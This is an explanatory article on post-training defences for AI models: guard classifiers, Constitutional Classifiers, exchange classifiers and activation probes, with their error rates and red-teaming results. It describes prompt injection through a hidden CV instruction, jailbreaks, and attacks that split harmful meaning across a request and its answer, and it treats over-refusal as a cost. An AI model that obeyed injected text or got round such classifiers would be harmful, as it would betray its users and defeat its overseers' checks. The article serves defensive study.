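# Technical defences that reduce harm from general-purpose AI models after training

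## What these defences are and where they act

Deployment defences are algorithmic measures that reduce the chance or severity of harm from a general-purpose AI model after its training, without changing the model itself. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can. Examples of deployment defences include a filter that blocks a dangerous answer, a rule that stops an AI assistant from sending an email without its user's consent, and a statistical mark that lets a detector recognise machine-written text. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the terms "safeguards" and "guardrails". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, prefers "mitigations" in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), its account of its members' practices. These terms are broader than "deployment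 defence" because they often also cover changes to a model's training.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of these models are language models. A language model repeatedly computes which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. Software splits the input text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple, connected units. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples to improve the model's predictions. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same for every user and every request. The numbers that the layers compute while processing a text are called activations, and these change with every input.

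At the top of the stack the network produces a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software usually converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

where p(i) is the probability of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the "temperature" T sets how much randomness enters the choice. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such rounds. Many recent models first write out intermediate reasoning in the same way, and this text is their chain of thought.

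Everything the model takes into account must fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The window holds the user's messages, the answer so far, and any documents or web pages the service has fetched. The company that runs the service usually places a system prompt before these, with instructions about the assistant's role and limits. Users do not normally see this prompt. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

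The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Most deployment defences are part of the system around the model.

### Three sources of harm

In deliberate misuse, the user wants the harmful result. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps meant to defraud the people who joined them. It was one of the operations using Anthropic's model, Claude, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

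In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model processes on the user's behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. This can happen because current models do not enforce any boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's data. Both are text in a single sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts the next token. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, security researchers used prompt injection on a deployed product, ChatGPT, to extract a user's email, and OpenAI then blocked that method.

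Harm can also occur without an attacker. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who relied on the chatbot to evaluate symptoms and received a wrong diagnosis. The symptoms came from a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain, often a warning of a stroke, and the error significantly delayed treatment.

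Sorting harms by who has the bad intent is useful because it determines what a defence should look for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks this way into misuse, mistakes, misalignment (the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend) and structural risks (harms that arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault). The paper defines misuse as cases where the user gives the harmful instruction, which excludes the recruiter's case. Banning the recruiter's account would punish the victim, so a defence should inspect the CV instead. Mistakes are easier to defend against in one respect, because nobody is trying to evade detection, but the user also has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong. Misalignment calls for some of the same tools as misuse, including automated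 detection, which the Frontier Model Forum notes developers can apply to both.

### One request and the points where a defence can act

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to find a plumber's invoice and reply with a payment date. The service joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new request into one prompt. A defence can act on this prompt before the model processes it. A classifier, usually a smaller model that scores text as allowed or harmful, can check the prompt, or software can add warnings or mark the parts that come from outsiders.

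Whoever runs the model can read its activations as it processes the prompt. A probe, a very small classifier that takes activations as input, can search them for patterns that accompany harmful requests or deception. Software can also alter the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. In the next step, sampling, the service can rule out certain tokens or shift their probabilities before drawing one. If the model produces a chain of thought, a monitor can check that text too.

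To find the invoice, the model has to produce a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that instructs ordinary software to search the mailbox. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the software that carries out the call can block it, limit it to certain folders or require the user's confirmation. The search returns the plumber's email, whose text enters the context window as outside material. If the email contains an injection, it enters after any check on the user's original request, so the service has to check the prompt again each time new material is added. Sending the reply requires another tool call, which provides another chance to intervene.

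A classifier can also check the model's answer, either once it is complete or as the tokens appear, in which case it can cut the answer off partway. This can still miss some misuse, because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent, or spread the steps over several accounts. Detecting that requires logs of earlier conversations, which may reveal a pattern. Once text has left the service, the provider no longer controls it, but a detector can still find a watermark, which is a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words.

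Detection has to lead to some action. The Frontier Model Forum lists blocking or modifying the answer, ending the session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, informing the police. Developers typically match the response to the severity of the threat. The same detector can therefore harm innocent users much more in one product than in another, depending on what the developer does after it flags them.

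### What counts as a deployment defence

The definition has one condition, which is that installing the defence must leave the protected model's weights unchanged. One could check this by comparing the weight files from before and after, number by number. A defence can meet this condition even if it involved training, and most of the borderline cases come from confusing whether a defence involved training with whether it changed the protected model's weights.

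A trained classifier counts because it is a separate, sometimes large, model, and training it does not change the model that answers the user. A probe counts for the same reason, although it depends closely on the protected model and generally needs retraining when a new version comes out. The Frontier Model Forum also describes using another instance of the protected model as the classifier, with different instructions in its prompt. This counts because the instructions change but the weights do not. Steering also counts because it changes what happens inside the model during a request without changing the stored weights.

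Deployment defences exclude methods that shape the model's weights. Refusal training fine-tunes the model (that is, trains it further) on examples or ratings of good behaviour so that it declines harmful requests. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data acts before the weights are final. Unlearning is also excluded, even though developers apply it to a finished model, because it suppresses particular knowledge by modifying the weights. A watermark is a deployment defence if it works through the sampling of tokens, but not if a developer embeds it in the weights to trace copies of the model.

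Approaches to one problem can fall on different sides of the line. For prompt injection, David C lists detecting injection attempts, training models to give instructions priority over data, and highlighting to the model which parts of the prompt are data. Detection and highlighting are deployment defences and the training is not, though a product may well use them together.

Other classifications divide the field differently. Bengio and colleagues group technical safeguards by the stage at which they act, and their categories overlap with the definition as follows.

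| Category in the 2026 report | Techniques in it | Which are deployment defences |
|---|---|---|
| Developing safer models | Data curation, training on human feedback, training to balance differing viewpoints, adversarial training, unlearning, interpretability and verification tools | None; they shape the weights or examine the model for assurance |
| Monitoring and control | Hardware-based monitoring, monitoring of user interactions, content filters, monitors of internal computation and of chain of thought, human oversight, sandboxing (confining what an agent can affect) | All but hardware monitoring and human oversight |
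| Ecosystem monitoring | Model identification, tracing which model descends from which, watermarks and metadata, detection of AI-generated content | Watermarks and metadata in the output, and content detectors |

The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar line between measures that limit a model's capabilities or shape its behaviour through training and measures for "detection and intervention" and "access control". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mitigations at the level of the data, the model, the system and the wider ecosystem, and deployment defences fall mostly at the system level. Shah and colleagues' usage is the most likely to mislead, because their "deployment mitigations" include refusal training and unlearning. They group measures by purpose, which for this group is to keep bad actors from reaching dangerous capabilities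 through the normal interface.

### Why developers do not rely on training alone

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the simplest defence against misuse, but it does not work reliably. Bengio and colleagues find that developers still cannot fully prevent models from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its defences are meant to withhold, and one crowd-sourced project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Adversarial training helps, but developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

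Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. The Frontier Model Forum adds that patching each new weakness can cause over-refusal, where the model refuses legitimate questions, such as medical ones. Removing the capability would avoid the problem, but much of the knowledge is dual-use. What a model has learned about pathogens, for example, can help someone develop a vaccine or modify a dangerous microbe. Even when developers filter the training data to remove a capability, a model may still develop it from the harmless data that remains. The Forum reported that in 2025 developers relied more on measures after deployment than on unlearning and similar experimental methods, because they could implement and assess the post-deployment measures more reliably.

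A defence outside the weights is also easier to change. A company can adjust a classifier overnight, or set it differently for a children's tutor and for a verified laboratory, without retraining the model. Such a defence needs extra computation and often delays the answer. A deeper objection is that the model still has the capability, so anyone who gets past the defence has full use of it. Bengio and colleagues describe these external safeguards as imperfect too, especially against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind. The safeguards also protect only where somebody runs them, and a person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can leave them out. The argument for deployment defences is that they catch some of what training misses. Its strength depends on how much they catch and how many harmless requests they block.

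### How to count a defence's errors

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the defence acts. Any threshold leads to two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the defence wrongly flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Many papers instead report recall, the share of harmful cases that it catches. The following invented counts are for a service that receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

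| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is 10/100, or 10%, and the false positive rate is 999/99,900, or 1%. Despite these fairly low rates, only 90 of the 1,089 flagged requests are harmful, about one in twelve, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If every flag led to a suspended account, about eleven in twelve suspensions would be unjust. Raising the threshold might cut the false positives to 200 but increase the misses to 25. No threshold minimises both errors unless the detector separates the two groups perfectly, so a false positive rate means little without the miss rate at the same threshold.

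The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. It differs from the miss rate because a harmful request may slip past the classifier and still fail, if the model refuses it or gives a useless answer. The attack success rate also depends heavily on the number of tries allowed. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put the success rate of prompt injection, defined loosely as any input meant to circumvent safeguards, at about half when attackers had ten tries at a model. The figures came from developers and covered models released up to July 2025. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches one half when *p* is only about 6.7%. A developer could thus report either 7% or 50% for the same defence. Attackers also learn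 from their failures, so real attempts are not independent, and the single-try figure can understate the danger further.

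## Classifiers that read the conversation

A text classifier scores how likely the user's request, the model's answer or both are to break a rule. OpenAI ran such a filter before it launched ChatGPT, and the basic method has changed little since.

### From a written policy to a block

The developer writes a policy that lists what is not allowed. People or another language model then produce example texts and label each one according to the policy. The developer fine-tunes a fairly small language model on these examples to make a classifier, which gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the surrounding software blocks text that scores above it.

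*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation filter, explains how each step can go wrong. Vague labelling instructions made annotators fall back on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels made the classifier harder to train. Harmful examples were also scarce. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017%, about one in 6,000, involved threatening hate speech. To find more of them, the team used active learning, in which the current classifier scores a large sample of traffic and annotators concentrate on texts that score high or close to 0.5. This found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling. For the rarest categories, the team used GPT-3 to write synthetic examples.

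An early version of the filter rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, because mentions of the group had often appeared near abuse in the training data. The team then trained the classifier on 69,000 synthetic sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to random objects, so that it learned not to treat an insult or a mention of a group as hateful by itself. Classifiers still tend to react to harmless words that appear alongside harmful content.

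### Guard models anyone can download

Filters built for social media posts don't distinguish between a person asking for something and an assistant providing it. If a user asks how to buy a tiger and an assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, only the assistant has proposed a crime. *Llama Guard*, by Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023), presents a single classifier that treats judging the user and judging the assistant as separate tasks. The classifier's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated, and the probability of that first word serves as the score.

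The team built Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. During training they sometimes deleted a violated category from the list of categories and changed the label to "safe", to teach the model to apply only the listed categories so that other developers could substitute their own.

Many companies have since released guard models of this type, with much more data. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared the main open guards on six datasets of mixed harmful and harmless text. One of their two main measures was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

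F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also ran the guards on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The table gives the results for the largest version of each guard they tested.

| Guard model | Average F1 (out of 100) | Alarming-sounding harmless prompts correctly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 88% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 77% |
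| NemoGuard 8B | 83.2 | 80% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 80% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3 | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 95% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 93% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7 | 98% |

Apart from LLaDA-Guard, the guards with the best F1 block a fifth or more of the harmless prompts, and the guards that allow nearly all of them have a lower F1. This is partly due to the threshold, which Lek and colleagues set at 0.5 for every guard. A developer who tuned it for each product would get different numbers.

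Tuning would not fix the way the scores arise. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to the guards a few words at a time, the scores of most guards jumped from low to near certainty as soon as an alarming phrase appeared. Moving the same phrase to another place in the sentence could reverse the verdict. Their own entry, LLaDA-Guard, is an attempt to make the whole text count. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and flags the text when the difference

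s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

is above zero. Every word contributes to both estimates, so one phrase has less power to decide the outcome.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) addresses the same weakness through the training data. For every harmful subcategory in its policy, the developers generated harmless examples with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller of its two versions wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger version wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts.

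### Guards that take the policy as input

An ordinary classifier isn't given the written policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. If the policy changes, the developer has to relabel the examples and train the classifier again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes the developer's written policy as input along with the text to be judged. The model reasons through the policy in a chain of thought before it gives a verdict. A gaming forum could enforce a new rule about cheating on the day it writes the rule. NVIDIA has released a smaller guard model, described in *Opir* (2026), with a fast mode and a reasoning mode for custom policies.

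This flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks, and that the reasoning is too slow and expensive to apply to everything on a large platform. In its own products, OpenAI first runs small classifiers to pick out the conversations that need closer review. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2% on OpenAI's internal test, where an answer counts only if it is right under several policies at once.

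Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, measured how well such guards apply increasingly complicated policies. Each test case pairs a conversation with a policy, and the guard has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually about six. With some 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the full set right in 38.6% of cases. This fell to 2.0% when the researchers added exceptions and conditions, and to 0.2% when they rewrote the rules in invented terminology. GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% on the same three versions. Naming every broken rule is a harsher test than deciding whether to block, because one missed rule out of six counts as a failure. The guard could apply most rules but often failed to work out how they fit together. When it judged one rule at a time, with any relevant exceptions attached, its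 score on the policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%.

Older guards respond even less to a new policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026) tested Llama Guard on random posts from the social network Bluesky. It scored an F1 of 0.14 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Llama Guard was trained on conversations with assistants, so social media posts are unlike its training data. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that developers can adapt it simply by swapping its list of categories.

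### Constitutional Classifiers

The guards so far cover a broad range of unwanted content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed a narrower and more dangerous category: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, because a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use to someone without expertise. Such a person would need help with many steps of a weapons project and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

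The method begins with a constitution, a plain-language list of what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed content matters because it shows the classifier what not to flag.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests covering every category in the constitution and answers them. The developers translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they use a model to invent new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. They also add ordinary harmless requests to limit false positives. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate a new training set.

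The data trains two classifiers. The input classifier judges the request before the model answers. The output classifier judges the answer while the model is writing it, because users expect to see the text appear as the model produces it. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Its training minimises

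L = λ · L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first T′ tokens))

where the sum runs over every length T′ from one token to the whole answer. Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate p moves away from y. The first term keeps up the model's skill at ordinary text prediction, with a weight λ. Over the course of training, p shifts from the score at the current token to the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single high score ends the answer for good.

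### How well they held up

Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a defence in order to measure and improve it. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one attack that got answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total, and none succeeded. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

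The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. The team then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons, with a larger list of allowed content and new thresholds. On a set of automated jailbreak attempts, the model blocked 14% without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this increase was not statistically significant. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, which suggests that the increase in refusals was small in large part because the new version guarded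 a narrow topic.

Human attackers had so far tested only the prototype, and the deployable version had faced only a fixed set of prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with an attack that Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and the company paid them $55,000 in total. The conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the demo showed that a motivated group could defeat the system within days.

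The programmer Simon Willison objected on a personal blog to counting only universal jailbreaks, since an attack that worked on some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. The prototype had such gaps. Sharma and colleagues report that nine submissions got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. They reply that an attacker with a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step of a ten-step project would have a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting one at every step. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that partial answers are of little use. An attacker with some training could fill in missing details from textbooks, so Willison's objection applies most strongly to the people most able to do harm.

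### Reading the request and the answer together

The two classifiers share a weakness because each judges only half of the exchange. An attacker can divide the harmful meaning between the request and the answer so that neither looks harmful alone. The output classifier may then let through an answer that is clearly harmful when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found this weakness in further tests. Such attacks also make the model less capable, because it has to solve a puzzle as well as do the task. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that a better-designed attack might reduce the model's capability less.

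Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it. It checks the request first, then keeps checking both as the answer grows. This needed no new kind of training, because the team gave the whole exchange to an existing input classifier.

Red-teamers attacked both the exchange classifier and the older pair of classifiers. An attack counted as a high-risk finding if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older pair had 13 such findings in 695,000 queries (about 19 per million), and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (about 9 per million). The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair because a larger model read the answers.

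The improvement is plausible, but these counts do not establish it. If the two systems were equally strong and each finding were independent of the others, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 findings about one time in four. Other results also suggest an improvement. Four attacks on the older system got all eight questions answered at the half-detail level, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier also refused less real traffic, 0.038% against 0.073%. The two systems protected different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which complicates the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they attribute most of the protection to the classifiers.

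### Why most alarms are false

Even when a classifier refuses less than 0.1% of requests, false alarms can far outnumber true ones if harm is much rarer than the 100 requests in 100,000 of the earlier example. Suppose a service handles 1 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 0.05%. It would flag about 500 harmless exchanges and 9 or 10 harmful ones. These figures are invented, but the false positive rate is realistic, since the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, which adds probes and a cascade, refused 0.05% of real traffic in total.

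The classifier catches 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 of the harmful exchanges, so 9 or 10 in practice. It also flags 0.0005 × 999,990 of the harmless ones, or about 500. The general formula for precision is

precision = d·π / (d·π + f·(1 − π))

where d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and π the share of exchanges that are harmful. Here it gives 1.9%, so about one alarm in 54 is real. Perfect detection would barely change this, because it adds only half a case on average. Making half of all alarms real would take a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, some fifty times lower.

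The larger HaloGuard's benchmark false positive rate of 3.5% would produce about 35,000 false alarms in the same traffic. Benchmark prompts are often harder than ordinary ones, so the real number would probably be lower. The rate also depends on who uses the service, as the Bluesky test illustrates. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 27 of 1,000 random posts as unsafe. The best model they tried, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, so it flagged about 18 of the unsafe posts and 15 harmless ones. On another 1,000 posts, from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, it flagged nothing.

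If an alarm only withholds one answer, 500 false alarms do little harm compared with the benefit of stopping nine attempts to build a weapon. But using the same classifier without a human check would be indefensible if each alarm led to a police report.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the false positive rate more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were about chemistry and all 500 false alarms fell among them, 5% of chemistry exchanges would be wrongly blocked, although the rate across all traffic would be 0.05%.

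### When the same words carry different intents

Some of those blocked chemists would have run into a problem that better training cannot solve, which is that people with different intentions can send the same text. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model the same question about how to exploit a software flaw. Of these, 990 want to test and repair their own systems and 10 want to break into someone else's. A classifier computes its score from the text, so all 1,000 requests get the same score, and any threshold blocks either all of them or none. The most accurate score possible is 0.01, the share of senders with bad intent.

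What remains is a judgement about costs. If p is the share of malicious senders, H the harm from helping one of them and B the benefit of helping an honest one, blocking makes sense when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Detailed help with producing a nerve agent could cause enormous harm, and few people have a legitimate need for it, so a developer can block the content without asking about intent. Constitutional Classifiers rely on this imbalance. In computer security, people who fix flaws routinely use working demonstrations of them, so the benefit of helping is also large and deciding what to block is much harder.

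Requests often contain clues to their purpose, and training pairs like HaloGuard's teach a classifier to use them, but an attacker can fake these clues. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that refusal training already fails against jailbreaks disguised as legitimate requests. A classifier that gives weight to a stated profession can be fooled in the same way. A classifier that reads the model's answer can separate a general explanation from usable instructions, but it can't determine from the instructions who will use them.

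The information that could separate the two groups lies outside the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that developers sort sensitive material into categories by topic and risk, and set a verification process for each category. A classifier would assign each answer to a category, and the system would release it only if the user had the right credentials. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to computer security, where the system would automatically block dual-use requests from most users but not from authorised researchers. In both schemes, the classifier identifies what the text is about, which it can do from the text alone.

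A classifier can still be wrong, and verifying users introduces other errors. Someone who steals an account gets its owner's permissions, and a self-taught researcher without an institution may be unable to prove a good purpose.

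## Probes on the model's internal state, and cascades

A text classifier is a second language model, and running it on every exchange adds computation to every answer. Some of this repeats work the protected model has already done, because that model's activations encode a good deal about the meaning of the text. A probe scores those activations directly, which takes so little computation that a service can run a probe on every exchange and keep the text classifier for doubtful cases.

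### What a probe computes

Suppose the activations at one token are the numbers a₁ to a_d. A linear probe has a weight for each of them and an offset b, and computes

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The second formula, the sigmoid function, turns the score z into a probability p between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95 and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. To train the probe, developers run labelled texts through the protected model, record the activations, and adjust w and b until p is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. Developers can use the same method to look for other properties, such as whether a statement is false.

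Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation a probe needs on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, which they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

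Each new model generally needs a new probe, so *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) examines how to predict a probe's performance before training it. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 open-weight models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The error is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for one that guesses.

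With a million labels, the error fell with the size of the model according to

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights in billions. In the Qwen2.5 family, on the task of telling true statements from false ones, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about 14%. In the other four families the cut ranged from 7% to 24%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best error, and the largest, with 72 billion, needed 240. This is good news for developers of the most capable models, since these are also the models whose misuse could do the most harm.

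### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Cunningham and colleagues wanted a probe that could stop a harmful answer partway, so it had to score the answer after every token. They changed the usual training in two ways to make this work.

One change deals with isolated spikes. A single odd word can produce a very high score in a harmless answer, and one alarm is enough to cut the answer off. The team therefore averaged the score over a window of 16 tokens:

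z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

If one token in a 16-token window scores 8 and the rest score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2. That token alone would have given a probability above 0.999. Harmful passages usually span many tokens, so their average stays high. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In live use, the software blends each new score into a running average, which requires storing only one number.

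The other change deals with the labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two answers might open with the same paragraph of basic chemistry, after which only one continues with something dangerous. The shared paragraph then has the label "harmful" in one training example and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The team replaced the ordinary penalty with a weighted one:

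L = Σ w(t) · BCE(y, σ(z̄(t))), with w(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, y is the label of the whole exchange, BCE is the same penalty used to train the output classifier, and w(t) is now the weight of token t in the sum. The weights add up to 1, and the tokens with the highest scores get most of the total. The team set τ to 1, so a token with an average score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can now give the chemistry paragraph a low score in both examples with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, any token with a high score takes up most of the weight and incurs a large penalty.

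The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. A probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and better than a classifier a third of that size. Leaving out either training change or using fewer layers made the probe worse. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so more of the false alarms would affect chemists and biologists.

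### Why probes miss requests in long texts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts for training, and a probe that worked on these could fail almost completely on the very long prompts that users also submit, such as a whole codebase with a question attached.

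The standard probe fails because it averages the scores of all the tokens in the prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 9 each, so its average is 9. If the user attaches 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the average drops to about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still computes an average, so harmless tokens can dilute its score in the same way.

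Taking the highest token score avoids this, because harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower it. But a harmless token is also more likely to score high somewhere in a prompt of 900,000 tokens than in a short one. As a compromise, the researchers computed a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and took the highest of these averages. The table compares some of their results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

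| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to single-token maxima after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
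| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. The researchers also searched for better probes using AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it found designs that also rely on maxima.

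The probe with the ten-token averages also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% respectively, so it was clearly better at unfamiliar inputs but still far from reliable. Many of the comparisons had wide error bars, and Kramár and colleagues could not name a single best design. Google nevertheless drew on the work to deploy probes in Gemini.

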